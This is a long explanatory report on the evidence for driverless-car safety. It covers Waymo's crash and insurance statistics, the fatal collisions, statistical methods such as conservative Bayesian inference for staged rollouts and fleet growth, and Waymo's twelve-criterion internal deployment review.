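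The researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. Only 22 per cent met or might have met that standard.

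By this count, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. The second figure is evidence against the idea that cautious robotaxis reduce one type of crash only by increasing another.

The results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and a 4 per cent increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's figure for San Francisco is a 90 per cent reduction. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods, and Waymo counts injury crashes, whereas IIHS also includes property damage. The IIHS benchmark also averages over the whole urban area without giving extra weight to the dense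 streets where robotaxis operate, which probably accounts for some of the gap. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81 per cent reduction across all four cities, very close to Waymo's own result.

Insurance claims are a different measure, because people claim against a driver's insurer when they think that driver was responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 3.8 million driverless miles with those for human drivers in a 2024 paper in the journal *Heliyon*. Property-damage claims were 76 per cent less frequent, and there were no bodily-injury claims. In a later study covering 25 million miles, there were 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims.

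Waymo's cars are new, and new cars have better brakes and warning systems whoever is driving. The later study therefore also compared them with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, a comparison that police data rarely allow. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of the cars explains very little. Waymo employees co-wrote the *Heliyon* paper, so these studies are less independent than the IIHS work, although they use an insurer's records.

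### The deaths

Human drivers at the 2025 national rate would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, at least two people had died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo.

A 27-year-old man died in San Francisco in January 2025. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light.

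The other death was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. An empty Waymo had slowed to 8 mph to turn into a parking lot and was yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company's federal filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A motorcyclist hit the Waymo from behind, and the collision threw the rider into the path of another car. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* reports that the driver of that car fled and that police later found the driver.

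Another death occurred in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)). The death falls outside Waymo's published comparison, which ends in June and does not yet cover Dallas.

Two deaths where human drivers would average three is weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers, because a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have two deaths or fewer 42 per cent of the time. The record is stronger evidence that the fleet isn't very dangerous, since one twice as deadly as human drivers would have only about a 6 per cent chance of two deaths or fewer. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths and doesn't publish them as a separate category.

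The benchmark of three expected deaths covers deaths of every kind, including those in crashes that somebody other than a careful human driver caused. So Waymo's count should include such deaths too, even though other drivers seem to have caused all of these collisions. Excluding them would bring Waymo's count to zero, but it would also mean excluding them from the benchmark, which would leave even fewer expected deaths to compare with.

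The deaths also show how demanding the prior belief behind the 69-million-mile result is. A fleet 100 times as safe as human drivers would average 0.03 deaths over Waymo's distance and would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of two or more. If all deaths count, Waymo's fleet is almost certainly not that safe, however well its software drives. An assessor could limit the claim to deaths that the vehicle causes, but would then need a human benchmark limited in the same way.

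The best evidence that driverless Waymos prevent deaths is therefore indirect. Serious injuries and deaths, counted together, have fallen sharply, and so have intersection crashes and collisions with pedestrians, which often kill. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the Waymo system in place of one of the drivers. The simulated system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

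If all this is true, deaths have probably fallen at least somewhat. But the simulations cover only crashes that humans have had, so they can't reveal a new kind of fatal mistake that only the software makes. If such a mistake were rare enough, it would hardly affect the injury figures either.

### The software keeps changing

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the vehicle stays the same throughout the test, but Waymo has updated its software many times over 271 million miles. Its record therefore combines results from several versions, some of which no longer exist. In principle, a good average across versions could hide a new release that performs badly.

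Waymo points to the stability of its results. After 170 million miles, it reported 92 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. In a June update, after 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported a 94 per cent reduction in serious crashes, and after 271 million miles the figure was 95 per cent. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent both times.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because each total includes all the earlier miles and can only change slowly. Subtracting the March totals from the June ones gives a better test. It leaves about 50 million miles, over which human drivers would have had roughly 160 injury crashes and Waymo's cars had about 30. The reduction for the most recent quarter alone is also a little over 80 per cent, with some uncertainty from rounding.

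Waymo's cars currently drive around four million miles a week, so a serious decline in safety would show up quickly in injuries. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars have about three. If a new release were as bad as an average human driver, the company could tell from a week's crashes. A release that doubled Waymo's rate might take a month to detect. Deaths would give no useful warning, because even a fleet as deadly as human drivers would average only one every five months.

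Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a new software version must drive to support the same claim about deaths as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, it needs to drive 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million, more than it would need if it were the first version and assessed with the original strong prior. At Waymo's pace, 19 million miles takes about five weeks and 170 million takes about ten months, which is a long time to go without changing the software.

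Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, accepts that the assumption of an unchanging car is normally wrong. In the exchange with Jones, he defends the calculation as a best-case check. If a company has too little evidence even when every mile counts, it can only have less when some of those miles were driven on old software.

### The company supplies the numbers

Waymo writes the crash reports, counts the miles and employs the researchers who developed the benchmark. It has an obvious interest in the result.

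Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and NHTSA can take action if the reports are inconsistent. Anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis, and IIHS reached a similar result on injuries after judging the crashes for itself. But Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and IIHS had to rely on that figure too. Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to cancel out the reduction in injury crashes. An error that large seems very unlikely, though a smaller one could still change the percentages.

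To match police data, Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one such crash from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Other drivers went around it for more than two minutes, until an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Because the Waymo was untouched, the crash would not count under this rule even if it had happened on a city street.

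Human drivers also cause crashes that involve no contact with their own cars, and the benchmark misses those too. Such crashes are rare. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and only two involved no contact with the Waymo. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, someone hit it from another direction or crashed into it while it was moving. The remaining four were unclear. One was a collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica. The car braked from 17 to 6 mph before impact but might have been going too fast for drop-off time.

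The newsletter relied on Waymo's own accounts of these crashes, which limits any judgement about fault. An earlier review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, covered 45 crashes. The clearest case it found against the company was a mechanical failure in Austin, where a front wheel came off a car and the passenger suffered a minor injury.

Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, call for independent oversight, including data access for outside researchers. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute praised the consistency of the results across cities, in a comment that Waymo published with its June update.

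### Freeways and new cities

Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS study both exclude freeways, so the published reductions give no direct evidence about Waymo's freeway service. Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections, while freeways normally have no traffic lights or pedestrians. A stopped car is also much more dangerous on a freeway than on a surface street. Waymo says it will publish separate freeway figures once it has driven enough freeway miles.

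The company's better reply is its record in Atlanta, where the streets and traffic were new to it. It needed only 5.4 million miles there to show a statistically significant 86 per cent reduction in injury crashes. Injury data evidently accumulate fast enough to check each city separately.

By June, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious injury, which the company reports as a 100 per cent reduction. That is too few miles to establish a reduction, because human drivers would have averaged only 1.9 serious-injury crashes over the same distance and would have had none about 15 per cent of the time.

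Success in Atlanta does not guarantee success in Minneapolis. None of the five cities in the data gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Zhao and colleagues treat a move to a new city like a change of software, so miles driven in the old city count for much less when the assessor doubts that conditions are similar.

### Tesla and the others

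All of this analysis is possible because Waymo publishes its mileage. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not the distance they drive, and a crash rate can't be calculated without both. Teoh and colleagues had planned to compare human drivers with every operator that reported its miles, but only Waymo did. IIHS counted 50 crashes likely to be reported to police that involved Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and ten that involved Amazon's Zoox. Without the mileage, nobody outside those companies can tell whether those counts are high or low.

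Tesla discloses even less. According to Understanding AI, it reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August 2025 to mid-March 2026, but it redacts almost everything else in its reports, including the description of what happened. If its record is that clean, Tesla could use it as evidence of safety. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet in Austin would need only about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was below the human benchmark Waymo uses there. Tesla would also have to say how many of those miles had an employee on board to intervene, because a supervised record reflects both the car and the supervisor.

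Smaller operators write fuller reports but have driven fewer miles. Over the same months, Zoox reported five crashes with injuries, and May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several small cities, reported two. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which kept the vehicle from steering itself, and it hit a fire hydrant. These counts include vehicles with a safety driver, so they are not comparable with Waymo's either.

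The largest gap in the record is in China. Baidu announced in February 2026 that Apollo Go had driven more than 118 million miles without a human driver, which by Kalra and Paddock's estimate is almost enough to measure an injury rate to within 20 per cent. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data from which anyone could calculate that rate. Steven Shladover, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove the public's posts showing the cars crashing or in difficulty.

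## How limited operation builds confidence

Proving a death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles, far more than a company can drive before it carries the public. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, therefore ask how likely a fleet is to get through a limited amount of further driving, such as the next six months, without a mishap. If the chance is good enough, the fleet runs for that long. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports a longer period or a larger fleet. If the design turns out to be bad, starting small limits the harm, as in the mayor's trial of 100 cars.

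The assessor chooses what to count as a mishap, such as a death, any crash, or a lapse that might have led to a crash. Only events caused by the design of the automated driving system (ADS) count, so the calculation excludes a crash in which a drunk driver hits a stopped robotaxi.

### From a clean record to a forecast

The calculation starts with the probability P that the vehicle's mishaps are rare enough to ignore. The assessor judges P from design reviews, simulations and track tests before the cars enter service. In the simplest version, P is the probability that the design has no dangerous faults. With probability 1 − P, the vehicle instead has some unknown chance q of a mishap on each trip.

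The cars then make n trips without a mishap. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that they will make m more:

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Nobody knows q, so conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses the value that makes the result lowest. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that spreading probability over several values of q never gives a lower result than this single worst value. The worst value is moderate because a vehicle with a very high q would already have had a mishap, and one with a very low q would probably not have one in the next m trips.

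Suppose P is 90 per cent and the assessor wants to know about as much driving again, so that m equals n. The worst flawed vehicle then has about a 49 per cent chance of getting through the first n trips. Imagine 10,000 designs, of which 9,000 are harmless and 1,000 have this flaw. All the harmless designs and 487 of the flawed ones get through the first n trips, and 237 of those 487 also get through the next n. The chance that a design with a clean record keeps it is

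(9,000 + 237) / (9,000 + 487) ≈ 97.4%

When the further driving is nine times as long as the first n trips, the worst case is a milder flaw. Of the 1,000 designs with this flaw, 768 get through the first n trips, and 71 of those also get through the next 9n. The other 9,000 designs have no flaw and get through both. The chance that a design that got through the first n trips also gets through the next 9n therefore falls to 9,071 / 9,768, or about 92.9 per cent.

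These percentages depend on the ratio of future driving to past driving, not on the length of the record alone. Ten clean trips support 97.4 per cent confidence in ten more, and ten million support the same confidence in another ten million. As the ratio grows, confidence falls towards the 90 per cent the assessor started with. But for a fixed period ahead, confidence rises as the record gets longer. If the fleet stays the same size, ten clean years support 99.6 per cent confidence that the eleventh will also be clean.

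The confidence horizon comes from running the calculation in reverse. The decision-maker chooses an acceptable chance of a mishap and works out how much future operation stays within it. Bishop and colleagues calculated how strong the prior belief has to be for different horizons:

| Horizon, as a multiple of past operation | Belief needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
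| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the bottom row, the assessor has to be almost as confident before the driving as after it, because a clean record adds very little confidence to a forecast covering a hundred times as much driving. The record helps much more when the forecast covers only the same amount of driving again. In that case, a prior belief of 82 per cent is enough to give 95 per cent confidence after a clean record.

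### Where the belief comes from

A sceptic who doesn't accept P can reject the whole calculation. If P is 50 per cent instead of 90, a clean record supports only 83 per cent confidence that the same amount of further driving will also be clean. If P is 10 per cent, that confidence falls to 48 per cent.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing P on how an organisation's similar earlier products turned out, or on the share of faults that its checks are known to catch. They admit that few organisations have such data. They also distrust expert intuition here, because people judge probabilities well only when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Someone who assesses safety-critical software may see only a few products in a career.

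Even expensive checks can miss serious faults. Bishop and colleagues note that the early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

A clean record rules out a flaw far too easily under the neutral-looking assumption that every value of q is equally likely if the vehicle is flawed. This assumption looks cautious because the average flawed vehicle would have a mishap on every second trip, but a vehicle that bad would almost never complete 1,000 clean trips. With P at 90 per cent, this assumption puts the chance of a mishap in the next 1,000 trips at about one in 18,000, compared with one in 38 in the worst-case calculation.

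Bishop and colleagues also work through an example for public roads. Their assessor is 80 per cent sure that the accident rate is no more than one per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90 per cent chance of no mishap during testing. According to the table, past operation then supports three times as much further operation. One car drives for a month, three cars drive for the next month and nine for the month after that. Together they have then completed 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39 vehicle-months, or 4.3 months for the nine cars.

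The method cannot justify the first month of this plan. The car has no record yet, and in the worst case it is flawed and has a mishap at once, so the assessor's confidence is only the original 80 per cent, below the required 90. The company would need some other protection for that month, such as a safety driver.

The example also applies only to a limited amount of driving. No one can credibly claim that a robotaxi has no dangerous faults, so the assessor assumes a very low accident rate and treats it as zero. That is reasonable for the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres, because the chance of an accident over that distance is 1 per cent at the assumed rate. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about a day, so the method in this simple form suits a test fleet or a very early service but not a company of Waymo's size.

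### When the fleet grows

The confidence horizon is an amount of driving, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner and decision-makers have less time to review new evidence and act on it.

One of the paper's cases is a fleet built for a restricted site, such as a mine. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. With a 92 per cent prior belief and a required 95 per cent chance of no mishap, the horizon is five times that total, or 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to reach the horizon. If the company instead adds ten vehicles every month, the fleet will reach it in ten months. Adding three a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps the horizon from falling below 15.4 months.

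There is a simple formula for a company that starts from nothing and adds vehicles at a constant rate. The fleet grows in proportion to time, so its total driving grows with the square of time. If the fleet has operated for a time t and the horizon is k times its past driving, the calendar time h until it reaches the horizon satisfies

(t + h)² = (k + 1)t²

which gives

h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

When k is 5, h is about 1.45t, so a year without incidents supports about 17 more months of operation. If the fleet size were constant, it would support five more years.

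The number of vehicles added per month does not appear in the formula, because a faster production line increases past and future driving in the same proportion. But speeding up production later shortens the horizon. In the paper's example, quadrupling production after five years cuts a company's horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5, and the company needs three more clean years to get back to 7.2.

Robotaxi companies often want to grow faster than this, doubling their fleets at regular intervals. In each interval, such a fleet drives about as far as in all the earlier intervals combined, so the horizon is one doubling time when k is 1. In general, it is log₂(k + 1) doubling times, or about 2.6 when k is 5. The horizon never gets longer, however good the record, because the fleet's yearly mileage grows in proportion to the miles it has already driven.

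A regulator could use this to limit how fast a fleet grows. If she wants the horizon to stay at least a year long, so that she has time to investigate problems and change the licence, then with k at 5 the fleet should take at least 4.6 months to double. Waymo plans to double its fleet faster than that, between October and the end of 2026, but doesn't plan to keep up that pace in 2027.

### A new city, season or software version

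The reasoning so far applies when the same vehicle keeps operating in the same conditions, but a company that expands usually changes at least one of these. If the new conditions are probably, but not certainly, as safe as the old ones, it seems wrong for an assessor either to discard the old record or to count it in full.

Zhao and colleagues treat a move between cities in the same way as a change of software version, so the required mileages are the same. If a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a death in City A, and the assessor is certain that its death rate will be no higher in City B, it needs no test miles there. If the assessor is 99 per cent certain, confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers in City B starts at about 94 per cent, just short of the required 95, and the vehicle needs 19 million miles there without a death. If the assessor is only 80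 per cent certain, confidence starts at about 74 per cent and the requirement rises to 170 million miles.

That last requirement is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor's strong belief about City A, based on the vehicle's design and testing there, applies to City B only through the comparison between the cities. An assessor with equally good direct evidence about the vehicle in City B should use it.

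A longer record in City A usually helps, but only up to a point. If the vehicle drives so far there without a death that even a car 100 times as safe as human drivers would probably have had one, the assessor might reasonably suspect that City A is unusually easy. The vehicle could still be no safer than a human driver in City B, so the longer record would increase the number of miles the company needs to drive in City B.

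Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied similar reasoning to seasons. In their numerical example, which counts driving scenarios instead of miles, a vehicle operates in one city through autumn and winter and then through spring and summer. Difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14 per cent of the total in winter but only 9 per cent in summer. They therefore assume 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

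They then ask how confident the assessor can be that the vehicle will fail in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 per cent, the same gain as about 120 more summer scenarios would bring. In this example, then, eight winter scenarios add about as much confidence as one summer scenario. Winter scenarios count for even less relative to summer ones as the winter record grows, because more winter driving can't remove the 10 per cent doubt about whether winter is a fair guide to summer.

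This reasoning depends on the assumption that the new setting is "no worse than before". A smaller share of difficult scenarios supports that assumption but does not prove it. Suppose the vehicle fails in two out of 1,000 difficult scenarios in winter and almost never in easy ones, which gives an overall failure rate of 0.28 per 1,000. In summer it meets a third fewer difficult scenarios, but these include low sun and crowds of cyclists, and it fails in four out of 1,000 of them. Its overall failure rate therefore rises to 0.36 per 1,000.

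The assumption is also hard to defend when the new place contains something the vehicle has never encountered, such as trams or snow. The example goes from winter to summer, and the same argument wouldn't support a move from summer to winter. Estimating failure rates separately for each kind of condition, as *CUBICS* (2026) does for the machine-learning parts of a vehicle, can reduce the problem. If the vehicle fails more often in rain, the assessor can then recalculate its overall rate for a wetter city. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to set a cautious upper limit on the probability of failure when the mix of conditions in use differs from the mix in testing. Neither approach helps with a condition that was missing from the tests.

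New software raises the same question as a new city, though Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave it to future work. A steady trend of improvement doesn't settle it because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a company's failure rate can fall for years even though some updates make the vehicle worse. The assessor needs to know about the latest update, and a forecast based on the trend would miss a bad one until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues are particularly wary of trends in disengagements, when a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less closely, so they take over less often even when they should.

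### What a crash log leaves out

CBI always gives the most pessimistic result that fits the evidence. Salako and Muhammad showed in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026) that this result can still be too optimistic when the records leave out detail.

One example is a safety monitor, software that checks what the car is about to do and either allows it or steps in. The monitor can fail by stepping in when there is no danger or by not stepping in when there is. A detailed log records which of these happened, while a coarse log records only that the monitor failed.

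The two logs support exactly the same confidence until there is a failure, but after one failure they can differ greatly. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many correct decisions the monitor would need to make after its failure to restore 95 per cent confidence. A monitor that had already made about 900 billion correct decisions would need about ten trillion more with the detailed log, and about a thousandth of that with the coarse log.

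This happens because a detailed log gives a sceptic more evidence to argue from. Suppose it shows that the monitor missed a hazard. The sceptic can argue that a good monitor would hardly ever miss a hazard, and that almost all its rare mistakes would be needless stops, so this monitor probably isn't good. If the log records only "one failure", the sceptic can't argue this, because the failure might have been a needless stop. The assessor who uses the coarse log seems cautious but has left out a possibility that would lower confidence.

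If the sceptic can also claim that a good monitor would never miss a hazard, no number of later successes will restore confidence. Evidence that every real monitor occasionally makes both kinds of mistake would rule out this extreme position. The numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad don't convert them into crashes per mile. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, a practical remedy is to do the calculation for every combination of types that could have occurred and use the lowest result.

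Better logs would help, but failures can still be hard to classify. If the monitor stops the car and no crash follows, the stop may have been unnecessary or may have prevented one. Engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, usually in simulation, so the reliability of their answer depends on the simulation.

### After a mishap

In the simplest version of the method, a single mishap removes the justification for continuing. The assessor's confidence came from the possibility that the vehicle had no dangerous faults, and the mishap rules that out. The worst-case assumption is then that mishaps are frequent.

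Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, because it matches how people treat equipment they had thought nearly immune to design faults. They describe three responses to a mishap. The operator can withdraw the system and repair it, which creates a new product that needs a new prior belief and a new record. It can show that the design did not cause the mishap. Or it can accept that there is a fault but show that the fault causes mishaps rarely enough to tolerate.

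Such a drastic reaction makes sense early on. If a company aims for fewer than one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, a vehicle that only just meets the target has about a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident in its first 100,000 kilometres. An accident that early therefore strongly suggests that the vehicle has missed the target.

It makes less sense later, because the same vehicle has about a 10 per cent chance of an accident in its first ten million kilometres and about a 50 per cent chance by 70 million. An accident after ten million kilometres might be bad luck, but a vehicle ten times as dangerous would also have a better than one in three chance of driving that far without one. Bishop and colleagues admit that their method can't yet distinguish these cases. Ordinary statistics can, but only after much more driving and probably several more accidents.

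Zhao and colleagues have a version of CBI that allows for deaths, but it requires far more driving after one. Suppose a fleet has one death after driving the 69 million death-free miles that, combined with a strong prior belief, show it to be at least as safe as human drivers. Under their formula and assumptions, the fleet would have to reach a total of about 1.56 billion miles without another death to restore the same confidence. The standard calculation without a prior belief requires about 435 million. The strong prior belief reduces the mileage needed before any deaths, but after one death it adds more than a billion miles because its worst-case version treats a "very safe" vehicle as one that almost never kills anyone.

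Even a very safe fleet will have some mishaps if it is large, so the regulator needs to know how many to expect and whether the rate is rising. Bishop and colleagues say their model would need to be extended to cover this. They also warn against assuming that a repair always helps, because with machine-learning software a series of repairs might move the mishap rate up and down without lowering it overall.

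### How far real roads fit the model

The calculation assumes that every trip has the same chance of a mishap and that one trip's outcome does not affect another's. Bishop and colleagues consider this a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare. But cars in a fleet share software and often meet the same conditions on the same day, so their mistakes can be related, as when several Waymo cars drove into the same freeway construction closure.

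If failures cluster, successes do too, so a long record without failures may be a single lucky run. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied how much a small doubt about independence matters. In one of their examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99 per cent confident that the system fails no more than about once in 21,000 uses. If the assessor allows a 0.35 per cent chance that failures cluster, the failure rate that can be claimed with the same confidence rises to one in ten.

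If the tests might not reveal failures, more clean tests can eventually reduce confidence. A very long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests may all have been easy or may have missed failures, rather than that the system is good. This doesn't happen if the system could plausibly be free of faults, because a fault-free system would also pass every test. A few failures can help by showing that the tests can reveal them. But if the failures come one after another, the system needs far more testing than if they are spread out.

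The one-in-ten result comes from an extreme case, in which a single success practically guarantees that every later test will succeed too. That assumption is much more plausible for ten cars on one set of streets during one dry month, roughly the first stage of a rollout, than for cars driving in five cities in all weathers. A company can make that stage more informative by spreading its cars over different streets, hours and weather within the operational design domain (ODD). A single test car can't cover much of this variety, and an assessor can learn little about winter performance from a summer of driving.

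The model also requires the vehicle to stay the same. That is realistic for an automated lorry in a mine, where the operator avoids changing safety-critical software and the surroundings are predictable. On public roads, companies update their software often, so the calculation strictly applies only between updates, or across them if the company can show that each new version is no worse than the last. Bishop and colleagues still expect the model to be useful when its exact numbers aren't reliable, because it shows how an expansion plan affects risk. A city could use it to compare two growth plans for the same fleet, even if it didn't believe the 95 per cent figure for either.

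## Who decides on the next stage, and on what evidence

For most American robotaxis, the company makes nearly all the decisions about when to begin the next stage of a rollout. Regulators are involved at a few points, usually to approve a large area or a kind of vehicle, and the company then chooses how fast to deploy under that approval.

### San Francisco, from maps to freeways

Waymo's rollout in San Francisco took years and needed permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi-like services, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

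| Date | Step | What Waymo could newly learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2021 | Staff map the streets, then supervise the cars from the driver's seat | The layout of the city and where a human has to take over |
| August 2021 | Selected residents ride, with a specialist still at the wheel | How people behave at pickups and drop-offs |
| March 2022 | Employees ride with nobody in the driver's seat | Whether the car copes when no one can take the wheel |
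| After November 2022 | Invited members of the public ride without a driver | How strangers to the technology use it |
| August 2023 | The CPUC allows paid driverless rides | What happens at much higher mileage |
| June 2024 | Anyone with the app can hail a car | How the service handles unrestricted demand |
| August 2024 | Employees ride driverless on freeways | How the car handles high speeds |
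| November 2025 | The public rides on freeways | How often rare freeway hazards occur |

The CPUC issued Waymo four permits between July 2019 and August 2023, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the commission. The first covered rides with a safety driver, and the last covered paid rides without one. One of the two in between covered paid rides with a safety driver, and the other covered free rides without one.

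The DMV also loosened the weather limits. Its original deployment permit, from September 2021, allowed driving in rain and light fog. The current permit allows driving in all rain and fog, at any hour and on roads with any speed limit, and excludes only widespread snow or ice.

Several of these steps changed who sat in the car. Employees are good first passengers because they have agreed to the ride, know what the car is supposed to do and can describe a fault precisely. But a cyclist in the next lane faces the same risk whoever is in the back seat, so the choice of passenger matters less than it seems. For people outside the car, the main change came in March 2022, when Waymo removed the driver. After that, their risk depended mostly on how many miles the cars drove and on which roads.

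Waymo took 34 months to go from its first invited riders to open service in San Francisco, and only about six in Dallas. Some of that reduction is reasonable, because the car already had a long record in other cities. But Waymo itself judged how much of that record applied to Dallas.

### Twelve criteria

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says that the company holds a formal review before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by nine Waymo employees, sets out the twelve criteria that the reviewers apply. Three concern the design, six the driving, and three the handling of known problems.

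| Tests of | Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Design | System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test |
| Driving | Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start |
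| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High severity | Situations likely to cause serious injury |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, ranked by their worst plausible result |
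| | Risk management | Any risk still above "very low", and whether staff resolve it on time |
| | Field safety | Monitoring in service, including the power to suspend it |

In the collision-avoidance tests, another road user does something dangerous and the reviewers compare the ADS's response with that of a reference driver. Waymo's reference is a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, which is a higher standard than an average human driver. But the reviewers grade scenarios in groups, so the ADS can do worse than the reference driver in one scenario and still pass if it does better in others.

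To predict collision risk, Waymo's engineers simulate what would have happened if test drivers had not taken the wheel. They add the simulated crashes to the real ones and compare the total with a human benchmark. This makes miles driven with a test driver far more useful, provided the simulation is realistic.

The impeded-progress criterion covers bad stops like the one near the Golden Gate Bridge. Reviewers set target rates for stops close to high-speed roads and for delays to other drivers.

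Waymo does not combine the twelve results into a single score. Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet express so many kinds of risk as one number. No criterion outranks the others. One failing indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked a deployment or restricted one already under way.

There is a statistical reason for a company to let a release through with a failing indicator. If each of the twelve tests wrongly failed a good release one time in 20, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false failure would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. A rule that every test must pass would then stop nearly half of all good releases. The alternative is to rely on judgement, but people who want to launch a product can misjudge whether it is ready.

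### Three levels of review

Each criterion has an owner, an expert who proposes its target and reports on every release. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reads the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax a target once the results are in.

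The board attaches limits to each approval. It can exclude difficult driving conditions such as dense fog from the operational design domain, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow more miles in one city than in another. It also decides how gradually new software spreads through the fleet.

Releasing software gradually limits the harm from a bad release but makes the problem slower to detect. If a release doubled Waymo's injury-crash rate and went to every car at once, it would cause about three extra injury crashes a week. In 5 per cent of the fleet, it would cause about one every seven weeks. But a doubling that takes a month to detect across the whole fleet would take well over a year to detect in 5 per cent of it. During a partial release, the company can detect only gross failures from crash counts and has to rely on near misses, traffic violations and simulation to find subtler ones.

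### What an outsider can check

Waymo wrote the criteria, sets the targets, runs the tests and judges the results. Favarò and colleagues do not publish the numerical targets but expect industry and regulators to agree on minimum targets eventually. A separate team at Waymo writes the safety case, the documented argument that the whole process works, and another reviewer inside the company checks that team for bias.

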